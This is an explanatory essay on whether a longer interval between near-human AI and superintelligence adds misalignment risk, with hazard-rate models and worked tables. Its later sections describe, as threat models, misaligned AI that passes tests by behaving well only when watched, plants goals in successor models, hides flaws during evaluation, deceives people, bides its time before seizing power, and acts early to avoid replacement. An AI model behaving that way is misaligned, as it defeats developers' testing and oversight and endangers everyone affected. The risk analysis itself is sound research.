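# Whether a longer interval between near-human AI and superintelligence adds misalignment risk

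## The interval before superintelligence and the claim that a longer one adds risk

Many AI researchers expect AI systems to match people at most intellectual work and later become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody knows whether the interval between these two points will last months or decades. Those who worry about AI have mostly hoped for a long interval, since it would leave time to learn from systems that people can still correct. An opposing argument is that the interval is itself dangerous, so each added year is another in which something can go badly wrong.

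A near-human misaligned system is an AI of roughly human ability that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told the interviewer Fitch that people might hope to keep control simply by giving AI systems goals aligned with their own, but that researchers working directly on the problem have found this much harder than expected. Misuse is a separate danger from misalignment, in which a person with bad intentions uses an aligned AI to do harm, for example by ordering it to design a weapon. A long interval may also allow more time for misuse, but better alignment would not prevent it.

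### Length, starting date and whether the interval has begun

Writers on the subject usually call the transition from near-human AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) contrasts a hard takeoff, fast enough to cause a break in history, with a soft one, in which change is incremental and the machines do not go through exponential cycles of self-improvement. Some people use "slow takeoff" to mean that capabilities rise without sudden jumps, and others to mean that they rise over a very long time, even centuries. The claim that a longer interval adds risk is about duration. Sudden jumps matter to it indirectly, because a lesson learned on one system may not carry over to a much more capable one.

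The interval's length is also separate from its starting date. AI could reach the near-human level in 2027 or in 2045, and in either case take one year or twenty to reach superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly separates the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) becomes technically deployable from any deliberate delay between that point and its release at scale. He thinks small changes to the delay probably matter more than equally small changes to the arrival date. His delay differs somewhat from the interval discussed here, because he models a pause before a finished system goes into wide use, whereas near-human systems may already be in use across the economy for much of the interval.

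When the interval starts could still affect how long it lasts, and vice versa. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued for an early start, saying that it makes a slow takeoff more likely. Part of his reasoning is about "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly turn to AI. The longer they wait, the larger this stock may grow and the more abrupt the advance may be when they use it. People who have tried to make this case carefully accept that a late start followed by an equally long interval would be even better, but they doubt that this combination is achievable.

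In late 2026 the best AI systems outperform most people on many self-contained intellectual tasks, while people still choose the problems and supervise the longer projects. Whether that amounts to "most intellectual work", and so whether the interval has begun, depends on how one counts. It may have begun if the standard is tasks with a clear question and a checkable answer, but not if an AI must hold a research job for a year and handle the unexpected problems that come up. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him in June. If he is right and the interval has not yet begun, it will be short unless someone deliberately lengthens it.

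### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom compares the decision to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering bypass surgery. The disease carries a small chance of death each day, while the surgery carries a much larger chance of death all at once. The example also illustrates two terms used throughout the debate. The disease poses a state risk, which comes from remaining in a dangerous condition and grows with the time spent there. The surgery poses a transition risk, which comes from taking a step and doesn't depend on how long one waited before it. Waiting may make the surgery safer if a better surgeon becomes available, but the reduction in risk then comes from the surgeon's skill rather than from the delay itself.

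EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the term "step risk". Ord calls the same thing "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020). The two kinds of risk require opposite responses. As Fitch put it to Ord, people need to address state risks as fast as possible but manage transition risks carefully.

Measuring a state risk also requires a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet, and a cumulative risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe within a stated period. A hazard rate of 1% per year produces a cumulative risk of about 9.6% over ten years. This is slightly less than 10% because the 1% chance applies each year only if no catastrophe has happened yet. The hazard rate can also change over time. *Stable and unstable risks* (katydee) treats asteroid strikes, in a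 basic picture, as a roughly constant risk, while the chance of a devastating epidemic may well fluctuate. The hazard rate for near-human AI would surely change too, since the systems, their operators and the precautions around them would all be changing.

The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risk of "sitting around in our pre-AI situation" to be low compared with the step risk from AI. That judgement is about a world without advanced AI. People who think a long interval is dangerous are concerned with a later period, when many near-human systems are already running, and a low hazard rate before those systems arrive is poor evidence of a low rate afterwards. Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because their invention was a step that put the world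 into a state that has carried some risk ever since.

### The case that slower is safer

Before near-human AI exists, alignment researchers must work on weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Once it exists, they can alter it, probe it and watch it fail under controlled conditions. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", a burst of very rapid progress lasting perhaps weeks to months, with diminishing returns afterward. A slow and continuous takeoff would also let developers use each model to help align its successor. This works only if the older model is not much less capable than the one it examines, and if checking alignment research is easier than producing it. Both conditions are more plausible when capabilities rise in small steps.

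Regulators also benefit from a longer interval, since they mostly respond to things they can see and need time to draft rules and put them into effect. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a rapid burst of AI progress would force institutions to handle major problems much faster than they were designed to, with no room for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Ord pointed out to Fitch that humanity has learned well from its mistakes, but could not learn from an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys its prospects. A longer interval could allow smaller mistakes to happen first. An accident with a near-human system might frighten legislators, customers and shareholders while leaving them able to respond.

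Ordinary people would adapt too. They would learn which work they can hand to AI systems and which results they need to check, and they would have more than one chance to get this right.

Supporters of this view concede that a slow takeoff probably involves more actors than a single laboratory leaping ahead, and more proliferation (the spread of a given level of AI capability to more developers and operators). Their opponents consider this the central problem. The usual answer is that an early start limits the damage, because the leading developers are still few, mostly Western and comparatively willing to coordinate. But that answer depends on the starting date, and it becomes weaker as the interval lengthens because other developers have more time to catch up.

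### Four claims about added time

"A longer interval adds risk" bundles together four claims, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

The simplest argument is that hazards accumulate. If some near-human systems are misaligned and their developers have not noticed, each additional month of operation gives those systems more time to act on their aims. Bostrom lists this among the possible side effects of halting AI development, writing that a pause "prolongs the period during which the world is exposed to dangers" from existing AI. This matters greatly only if near-human systems can cause a catastrophe without first becoming superintelligent. A reader commenting on *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, argues that they could, because fifty million AI "geniuses" running in data centres at ten times human speed would already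 make a loss of human control highly believable.

Proliferation is a separate worry because it raises the risk per year. If a fixed number of operators each run the same small risk every year, the total risk still grows over time. But if the number of equally careless operators doubles, the yearly risk roughly doubles too, and newcomers may be more careless than the pioneers. Some newcomers will use open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with enough hardware run and alter them. A developer who discovers a flaw in such a model after release cannot recall the copies.

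A longer interval could also add risk through the new models that developers train during it. Each model generation, meaning a newly trained model that replaces or joins earlier ones, may be misaligned in a way that its predecessors were not. If each of twenty generations had an independent 1% chance of disaster, the cumulative risk would be about 18%, so a long series of cautious steps is not automatically safer than one leap. But a longer interval adds risk this way only if developers train more models in total. If reaching superintelligence takes a fixed number of generations, a longer interval spaces them out and gives engineers more time to inspect each one. The 18% figure also assumes that the generations fail independently, and models built by similar methods may well share faults.

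Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It could happen without an accident or an AI rebellion, and near-human ability could be enough to bring it about. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. A planned slowdown would not necessarily preserve the human role in production. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present one such plan, from a podcast interview recorded in July, under which only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Other sources of income and strong political rights might make up for the lost wages. If they did not, a population that depended on AI for income and administration would find it hard to halt AI development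 later, even with good reason.

### Two replies

Defenders of the long interval can grant much of this and answer that alignment knowledge grows faster than exposure. Exposure is how much misaligned AI could act on the world, which depends on how many systems are running, what permissions they have, who operates them and how long they run. Suppose the number of systems doubles in a year while the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe falls by two-thirds. The hazard rate then drops by a third. But the risk per system may not fall that fast. Engineers can work with faulty software for years without knowing how to fix it. After someone finds a fix, every relevant developer still has to adopt it, which may take years more. The fix must also keep working on stronger systems, and Irving, in Reed's account, expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. What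 counts as a long interval therefore depends on how long the alignment problem takes to solve, which nobody can yet say.

The other reply is that society may become better at containing misaligned systems, even if some remain. Companies can secure their networks, governments can rehearse their responses, and well-aligned AI systems can watch for dangerous ones. Having well-aligned systems does not guarantee this protection, because an AI designed to respect human independence might decline to stop people from building a dangerous rival. People may also grow complacent. They rarely check a calculator's arithmetic, and after years of reliable AI they may stop checking its work too and dismiss anyone who still worries as an alarmist.

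### Total misalignment risk

Both sides need a common measure. Let S be the chance that the world gets through the interval without a misalignment catastrophe, and let q be the chance of such a catastrophe at the step to superintelligence, given that the world has got that far. The world comes through everything with probability S(1 − q), so that

total misalignment risk = 1 − S(1 − q).

S depends on the state risk, and q is the transition risk. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t and the interval lasts T years, then S = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt), which falls as T grows unless the hazard rate drops to zero. Gradual disempowerment lowers S if people permanently lose their influence during the interval, and it raises q if they reach the step to superintelligence too weak to insist on precautions.

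In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) trades off the same two kinds of risk, with background threats to humanity supplying the state risk. Here near-human AI supplies it. Some invented numbers show how the trade works when the chance of catastrophe is 2% in each year of the interval:

| Length of interval | S | q | Total misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 20% | 21.6% |
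| 10 years | 81.7% | 10% | 26.5% |
| 10 years | 81.7% | 2% | 19.9% |

In this example, nine extra years of research halve q, the danger of the final step, from 20% to 10%, but still leave the world worse off. To break even, the research would have to cut q to about 4%. At a lower hazard rate of 0.2% a year, cutting q to 10% would be more than enough.

A longer interval can thus lower both q and S, so evidence about only one of them cannot settle the dispute. Someone who shows that alignment techniques improve with time gives a reason to expect a smaller q, but must still explain what happened to S in the meantime. Someone who counts the growing number of AI systems must likewise explain what happened to q. As the commenter on *The Adolescence of Technology* recognized, the earlier danger cannot be put off, because a world that fails to handle near-human systems gains nothing from knowing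 how to handle superintelligence.

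## Mathematical models of waiting

Total misalignment risk, 1 − S(1 − q), changes with the length of the interval because both S and q do. A model of waiting adds assumptions about how fast S and q fall as the interval lengthens, which make it possible to calculate the best length. Economists and philosophers built most of the existing models to study other dangers, such as ordinary deaths, pandemics and nuclear war, so the models have to be adapted to near-human AI before their results apply directly to this dispute. Nobody has measured the hazard rate of near-human AI or how fast alignment research lowers the transition risk, so the worked examples below use illustrative numbers to show how the models behave, not to forecast.

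### A rule for when to stop waiting

In Binder's 2021 model, someone can build superintelligence whenever they like. Until they do, the world faces a constant hazard rate h. If they build it at time t, it is misaligned with probability q(t) and humanity goes extinct. Otherwise it ends the danger for good. The chance of success is

P(t) = e^(−ht) (1 − q(t)).

The first factor shrinks as time passes and the second grows. Suppose that research lowers q at a constant proportional rate r, so that q′ = −rq. Differentiating P then gives

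P′(t) = e^(−ht) [rq − h(1 − q)].

Waiting helps while the bracket is positive, which means while

rq/(1 − q) > h.

The left side is the proportional rate at which the chance of a safe launch improves. The right side is the rate at which the world loses its chance to launch at all. Bostrom summarises the rule in similar terms, placing the best moment where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Setting the two sides equal gives the transition risk at which one should stop waiting:

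q* = h/(h + r).

The starting risk doesn't appear in this formula, so a world that begins with a 90% transition risk should stop at the same q* as one that begins at 30%, but it will take longer to get there.

For an illustrative case, let q start at 30% and halve every two years, which makes r about 0.35. The best wait then depends heavily on the hazard rate:

| Hazard rate per year | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of success |
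|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13.4 years | 0.3% | 98% |
| 1% | 6.8 years | 2.8% | 91% |
| 5% | 2.5 years | 12.6% | 77% |
| 10% | 0.8 years | 22.4% | 71% |
| 15% or more | none | 30% | 70% |

At a hazard rate of 5% a year, waiting two and a half years raises the chance of success from 70% to 77%. Waiting ten years lowers it to 60% because, although the transition risk falls below 1%, the chance of a catastrophe during the wait is 39%. Any wait longer than about six and a half years is worse than launching at once.

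The best wait is longest when alignment progress is neither very slow nor very fast. With a 5% hazard rate, it would be best not to wait at all if q halved only every six years, because too little would improve in the meantime. If q halved every eight months, the best wait would be about 1.8 years, since most of the work would soon be done. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own model.

A constant hazard rate also makes catastrophe certain in the long run, so under Binder's rule one should build superintelligence at some point, however dangerous it remains. Someone who expects the hazard rate to fall towards zero can reject that conclusion.

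Different people may also apply different hazard rates. If q falls by about 10% a year and humanity faces a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, then under the rule waiting should end once q reaches roughly 1%. A government that fears a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would stop waiting at about 9%. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could sometimes increase the danger, because it could make launching acceptable to such a government while humanity as a whole would still do better to wait. This happens only if something would otherwise have kept the government from launching later, such as a treaty or a more patient rival who launched first.

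### Hazards that depend on the level of technology

Binder's hazard rate does not depend on technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a hazard rate δ(A) that depends on the technology level, A, and reflects both the dangers and the protections at that level. For example, a world that can engineer viruses may also be better at making vaccines.

Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, X, and the chance of survival is e^(−X). Since technology passes through each level once in the model, one can add up over levels instead of years:

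X = ∫ δ(A) (dA/dt)^(−1) dA.

The term (dA/dt)^(−1) is the time the world spends at each level. Faster progress shortens that time and leaves δ(A) unchanged, so it lowers the cumulative hazard X. Suppose one stretch of development has a hazard rate of 2% a year. Crossing it in ten years adds 0.2 to X and leaves an 82% chance of survival, while crossing it in five adds 0.1 and leaves a 90% chance.

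If the interval is the one between near-human AI and superintelligence, this model is the clearest mathematical version of the claim that a longer interval adds risk. A slower transition would still pass through every dangerous level, and the world would spend more time at each.

If the next levels of technology are more dangerous than the present one, faster progress raises the hazard rate in the short term, even though it lowers the total risk. People living through an acceleration could easily conclude, wrongly, that it makes catastrophe more likely overall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider stagnation, in which technology stops at some level and the hazard rate stays above zero forever, making catastrophe certain. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the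 nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

Acceleration lowers the total only if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough for X to be finite. If X is infinite, survival is impossible on the existing path, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this first model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall that fast. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be more dangerous than near-human AI, and will stay so, can't use the model to argue for reaching it sooner.

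### Safety that improves with the calendar

The result also assumes that everything relevant to the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is the product of the technology level A and a factor x, where

A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(−2).

Here x stands for policies and protective tools that improve at a rate independent of A's growth. The cumulative hazard is the integral of (1 + t)^(k − 2), which is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1. Accelerating technology until k exceeds 1 therefore reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero.

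If the example is scaled so that the hazard rate starts at 2% a year, then with k = 0.5 the chance of catastrophe is about 3.5% over the first century and 4% over all time. With k = 1.5, it is about 30% over the first century and continues to rise towards certainty. The factor x is the same in both cases, but in the second, technology grows too fast for x to keep up.

Much of the dispute over a long interval is about which of these assumptions fits AI. Some protections clearly need calendar time, such as passing new laws and finding faults that appear only after years of use. If people do most alignment research, slower AI development also gives them more working hours for each step in capability. Under these assumptions, a longer interval could be much safer.

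Other protections arrive with the technology itself. If alignment research depends mainly on having near-human systems to study and to do the work, delaying those systems delays the protection too. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AI systems do all the alignment work, the time they have for it still matters.

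Stagnation in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model stops every technology, including protective ones. A pause on training more capable AI could instead let alignment research and network security continue, so that x improves while A stays fixed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that such selective measures may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything, and give the example of supporting vaccines while discouraging tools that make it easier to engineer pathogens.

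In their second model, policy can respond to danger. A planner decides how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard rate. As society grows richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less and survival is worth more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate can then rise at first and later fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. Expecting faster growth also makes the planner more cautious now, because there is more to lose.

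This is a real argument for speed, but it applies to AI only if someone can act like the planner. A laboratory that gives up revenue for safety may lose customers to a rival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration directly creates risk.

In slides also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) treat that second exception with a formula in which the danger comes from developing technology rather than from having it:

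δ = (dA/dt)^ζ f(A, x).

The function f measures how dangerous each new development is, and ζ measures how much speed matters. When the hazard is summed over technology levels, as before, each level contributes f multiplied by the speed of development to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed has no direct effect on the total, just as the risk in Russian roulette depends on the number of trigger pulls and not on the time between them. If ζ is 2, halving the speed halves the cumulative hazard. If ζ is 0.5, halving the speed raises it by about 41%.

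For AI, ζ might well be above 1, because developers who train several models at once have less chance to find a fault in one before repeating it in the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that, once policy is taken into account, acceleration can lower total risk even when ζ is above 1. But the formula shows that slowing down can have opposite effects on the danger of operating existing systems and the danger of creating new ones.

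### Bostrom's short pause

Bostrom applies a waiting model to AGI in which the main drawback of delay is that people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. He assumes that people now alive have on average 40 years left, which corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. In the model, a successful launch brings medicine that reduces the rate to 1/1,400 a year, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching at once and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%.

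That figure doesn't mean people should accept a 97% risk when they could wait for a lower one. If m₀ is the death rate before AGI, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and research lowers the launch risk at rate r, his simplest timing model has people stop waiting when the risk reaches

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With m₁ close to zero, this is almost exactly Binder's formula, with ordinary deaths as the hazard. If the risk again starts at 30% and halves every two years, the best wait is about 4.4 years.

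Bostrom then builds his "safety windfall" into the model. Progress is moderate in Phase 1, before AGI exists. Phase 2 begins when AGI is ready, and he divides it into four parts:

| Phase | Rough length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very rapid, as researchers test the actual system |
| 2b | About a year | Fast, with the easiest problems already solved |
| 2c | Several years | About as fast as in Phase 1 |
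| 2d | Indefinite | Very slow, dependent on fundamental research |

Under this schedule, the best pause is often a few months or a small number of years. A pause during 2a and 2b achieves most of the available safety improvement. After that, safety improves more slowly while deaths continue at the same rate. In some of his scenarios, it even helps to speed up Phase 1 to reach this productive period sooner. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

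The danger may not stay constant during the pause. Bostrom thinks that if mortality changed suddenly around the arrival of AGI, it would be more likely to rise than fall. Systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons or help start a major war, while new medicines would still need long clinical trials. When he doubles the death rate during Phase 2, the best pauses become modestly shorter, and he adds that a larger increase would shorten them more. Misaligned near-human AI could cause such an increase, since the hazard rate from it might be many times higher at the end of the pause than at the start.

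Another version of the model includes safety tests. The decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the first AGI is, and gives equal weight to seven levels of risk between 1% and 99%. Each time research cuts the risk by a further 20%, the system undergoes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is to launch earlier if the tests go well and later if they don't. In most cases where the system was fairly safe to begin with, this leads to a launch within a year or two.

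Bostrom's tests can separate terrible systems from passable ones, but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Bostrom also assumes that a dangerous system doesn't hide its flaws during testing. A misaligned AI that behaved well only when tested would pass too often, and the decision-maker would launch too early. Even accurate tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

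All these calculations count only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom chooses this perspective deliberately, leaves future generations for later work, and says that his results don't support any particular policy on their own. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity, so someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would leave them out of the hazard rate. In the illustrative case above, replacing Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year with a 0.1% risk of extinction lengthens the best wait from 4.4 years to more than 13. People now alive may also want humanity to continue after them, which a calculation based on their own life expectancy leaves out.

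### How a pause can do harm

The models treat waiting as something one can simply choose. Bostrom lists many ways a real attempt to pause AI might go wrong, besides prolonging exposure to existing systems, and several would raise the hazard rate. Development might move to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative countries or secret programmes. An exemption for national security could shift work from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment research. Countries might accuse each other of cheating, and an economic slump could make conflict more likely. A government strong enough to enforce the pause might also become a threat to its own citizens.

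Other failures would reduce the benefit of the extra time. Badly designed rules could make safety staff spend research time on paperwork. A pause that came too early, or warnings followed by no disaster, could make the public unwilling to support a pause when it mattered. AI companies might respond to the campaign by uniting against it and reducing the influence of their own safety researchers. A compute overhang could also build up, causing capabilities to jump when the pause ended. In the waiting model, q would then be higher after the pause than the steady decline at rate r implies.

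Bostrom also fears that a temporary halt could become permanent. This isn't obviously a failure for someone concerned only with misalignment, since a world that never builds superintelligence never faces the risk q. It would still face any hazard from its existing AI systems.

How a pause comes about affects which of these problems are likely. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts present leads at a few months, which might cover Phase 2a and little more. A government moratorium or an international ban could last long enough for slow research, but he considers these the most likely to backfire because they would bring more of the problems on his list.

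### How much improvement justifies delay

Carlsmith accepts the basic trade-off but thinks it favours a longer delay than Bostrom does. He starts from the current death rate of about 0.75% a year (60 million of the world's 8 billion people) and assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, or about 10% over a century. He concludes that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, delay is worthwhile as long as each year of it cuts misalignment risk by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The low end applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, and the high end to someone who gives great weight to the lives of people now alive.

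Binder's condition, rq > h(1 − q), gives nearly the same answer. It requires q to fall by more than h(1 − q) a year. If h is 0.75% and q is 20%, research has to lower q by more than 0.6 percentage points a year. Carlsmith thinks this is easy for at least several years if misalignment risk starts moderately high, though perhaps not for decades.

He suspects that Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% is much too high. That rate comes from dividing one by an average of 40 remaining years of life, which spreads everyone's eventual death evenly over time. Only 0.75% of people die in a year now, while the world's population is still fairly young. For a delay of a few years, the current rate seems the better guide. Using it in Bostrom's simplest formula lengthens the best wait in the illustrative case from 4.4 years to about eight.

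Carlsmith also doubts that superintelligence would end other dangers immediately. If the years after its creation remain hazardous, waiting sacrifices less than the models assume. People could also use weaker AI tools during the delay to reduce some of those dangers. Still, he disagrees with advocates who would continue a pause until they had a formal proof of safety. Once misalignment risk is low and falling slowly, further reductions may no longer justify the background risk.

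His biggest doubt about a delay of several years is that the background risk may not stay at 0.1% a year, because AI could give many more people the ability to cause a biological catastrophe, and defences might improve too slowly to compensate. He still expects the first gains from alignment research to outweigh this risk. He also notes that technical knowledge seldom gets worse over time, while a dangerous concentration of power could easily worsen during a pause. At q = 20%, a background risk of 3% a year would require misalignment risk to fall by 2.4 percentage points a year, thirty times the cut needed at 0.1%.

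### The shape of the risk curve

When q falls at a constant proportional rate, each year of waiting reduces it by less than the year before. Bostrom's phases make the early reductions even larger. Both assumptions favour short pauses and could be wrong.

Suppose that a good outcome requires people to solve every one of several problems. Let the chance of having solved a single problem after t years be f(t) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + t/10), which is 50% at the start, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty. The second decade adds half as much as the first. If there are four such problems and they are independent, the chance of having solved them all is f⁴, which rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

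The best wait is longer when there are more problems to solve. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, someone who faces one problem should wait about 2.5 years, which raises the chance of success by only about one percentage point. Someone who faces four should wait about 17 years, which raises the chance of overall success from 6% to 22%. The calculation for four problems assumes that progress on one doesn't help with the others.

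A long pause might be worth more per year than a short one for other reasons too. Efforts to enhance human intelligence could produce more capable researchers, but only after the enhanced people had grown up. Governments might also need years of argument before they understood the danger well enough to make good decisions, and nearly all the benefit of those years would come at the end. Binder's rule can mislead in such cases because it compares only the next moment's gain with the next moment's hazard. If little improves for ten years and a great deal improves in the eleventh, someone following the rule may end the pause in the first year and miss the improvement.

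People may therefore agree about the danger but disagree about pauses because they expect this curve to have different shapes. Those who expect most useful research to happen soon after near-human AI arrives have little reason to want a very long interval, while those who think the hardest work depends on slow changes in people and institutions have more reason to accept the hazard of waiting.

### Putting misaligned AI into the models

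A constant hazard rate suits ordinary deaths better than it suits near-human AI, where both exposure and the risk per unit of exposure can change. If exposure grows at rate g, the risk per unit of exposure falls at rate s, and the hazard rate starts at h₀, then

h(t) = h₀ e^((g − s)t).

When s and g differ, the cumulative hazard over an interval of T years is

h₀ (1 − e^(−(s − g)T))/(s − g).

If s > g, this total never exceeds h₀/(s − g), however long the interval lasts. If s ≤ g, the total grows without limit as the interval lengthens, and the probability of catastrophe approaches 1. In this model, the reply that alignment knowledge grows faster than exposure means that s > g.

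As an illustration, suppose the hazard rate starts at 5% a year and g is 0.5, so exposure grows by about 65% a year. The risk per unit falls by about 55% a year if s is 0.8, and by about 26% if s is 0.3. The next table combines these rates with the earlier transition risk, which starts at 30% and halves every two years, so launching at once would give a 70% chance of success in every row.

| s | Risk during the first five years | Success after a 2-year wait | Success after a 5-year wait | Success after a 10-year wait |
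|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 77% | 74% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 75% | 62% | 20% |

A two-year wait improves the odds in all three rows, even where exposure grows faster than alignment improves. The transition risk halves in that time, and the hazard rate hasn't yet grown enough to cancel the benefit. Over ten years the outcomes differ widely. If s is 0.8, most of the danger during the interval comes early, and further waiting adds little risk. If s is 0.3, after five years the hazard rate reaches nearly 14% a year, and the danger of the wait outweighs the benefit of a nearly safe transition.

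Having s above g is not enough to make a long interval safe. If s exceeded g by only 0.01 in this example, the total risk over an unlimited interval would be above 99%. Keeping the risk under 10% would require a gap of about 0.47, or about 0.1 if the starting hazard rate were 1%. A low enough starting rate could also make a short interval tolerable when s is below g. With a starting rate of 0.1% a year and s at 0.3, the risk over five years is less than 1%.

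The rates s and r are probably connected, because a discovery that makes near-human systems safer may also help with superintelligence. Experiments may show how fast alignment methods improve, but a method that works on today's models could raise s without raising r much. If neither rate improves, waiting only adds exposure, even though more research is most needed in that case.

Exposure also can't grow at the same rate forever, because chips and electricity are limited. If its growth slowed while alignment continued to improve, s would eventually exceed g even if it began lower, but the world would have to survive until then. In the meantime, a pause on training more capable models wouldn't necessarily lower g, because companies could keep adding copies of their existing models. Restricting the number of copies or their access to money, computers and weapons would lower g directly, whether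 or not anyone delayed superintelligence.

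## More developers and more model generations

Exposure also grows when developers train new models. Twenty model generations, each with an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, have a total risk of about 18%, as mentioned earlier. If five developers each train twenty generations, the total risk across all hundred models is 63%.

If the models instead all succeed or fail together, the total risk stays at 1% however many generations follow the first. The real risk probably lies between these two cases. For example, the training method that every developer uses might have a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, each generation has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe; otherwise, none will. Each generation, taken alone, still carries a 1% risk.

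| How failures are related | One developer, 20 generations | Five developers, 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 63% |
| Possible shared flaw | 8.8% | 10% |
| Perfectly correlated | 1% | 1% |

If all developers' models might share the same flaw, four more developers add little risk, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the flaw exists. The argument that a long interval is dangerous because it contains many model generations therefore holds only if the generations' failures are largely independent.

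Shared failures are also worse because a hundred models with the same flaw may all do harm at about the same time, leaving people with no well-aligned systems to help contain them. Independent failures would happen more often, but most other systems would be working properly each time.

### Why models might fail together

Developers copy each other's successful methods, train on much of the same text, and use similar tests, which may miss the same faults. A fault could also pass from one model to another, because a company may build a new model by training an old one further or by training the new one on a stronger model's output (distillation).

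*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how misaligned AI agents could deliberately embed dangerous goals in other models when writing their training data, or fail to report harmful behaviour when evaluating them. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors during the interval, later generations may share more faults with earlier ones.

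Other factors make failures less alike. Developers adapt their models to different tasks with different data, although researchers disagree about how much this matters for alignment. Some think the main training run fixes a general system's aims and later adaptation only directs it towards a task. Others expect adaptation to change the aims as well, so two models with a common ancestor could differ a great deal. Developers who don't know how to align a near-human system may also try many methods, which would make failures more varied but also improve the chance that someone finds a method that works.

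### Learning from years without a catastrophe

Uncertainty about the hazard rate also changes the cumulative risk. If the rate is known to be 5% a year, the risk over ten years is 39%. Suppose instead that the rate is equally likely to be zero or 10%. The average is still 5%, but the ten-year risk is either zero or 63%, which averages to 32%.

The total is lower because each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the lower rate. After ten such years, the probability that the rate is 10% falls from 50% to 27%, and the expected hazard for the following year falls from 5% to 2.7%. In this example, the expected hazard falls because people learn that the systems were probably safe from the start, not because anyone has made them safer. Likewise, twenty generations without a catastrophe would reduce the probability of a flawed training method from 10% to about 1.3%.

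This is some comfort to people who want a long interval, but it depends on the danger staying the same. Ten years without a takeover attempt by weaker models may be poor evidence about stronger ones. A misaligned AI might also understand that people would shut it down if it tried to seize power and failed. If AI systems learn to deceive people and judge their own chances before they are able to take over, they may wait until they expect to succeed, so the absence of earlier attempts would not show that they were aligned.

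Misaligned systems probably wouldn't all be so patient. Some would misjudge their chances, as people do. Others might reveal that something was wrong by deceiving people for smaller gains, such as by persuading a chief executive to hand over a company's money. A system that expected its developer to replace it with a model with different aims would also have a reason to act early. That reason would largely disappear if the replacement had the same aims, so models with a shared flaw might give less warning as well as fail together.

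### Whether a slower interval contains more generations

A longer interval adds no model generations if reaching superintelligence takes a fixed number of training steps. If there were twenty steps and engineers used the extra time to halve the risk of each from 1% to 0.5%, the total risk for one developer would fall from 18% to 9.5%. Some of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's transition risks are comparable to Russian roulette with a fixed number of trigger pulls.

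Companies release models to match a rival, lower the price or fix a fault, as well as when they reach the next necessary step towards superintelligence. If they keep to a regular schedule while capabilities rise more slowly, they will train more models before they get there.

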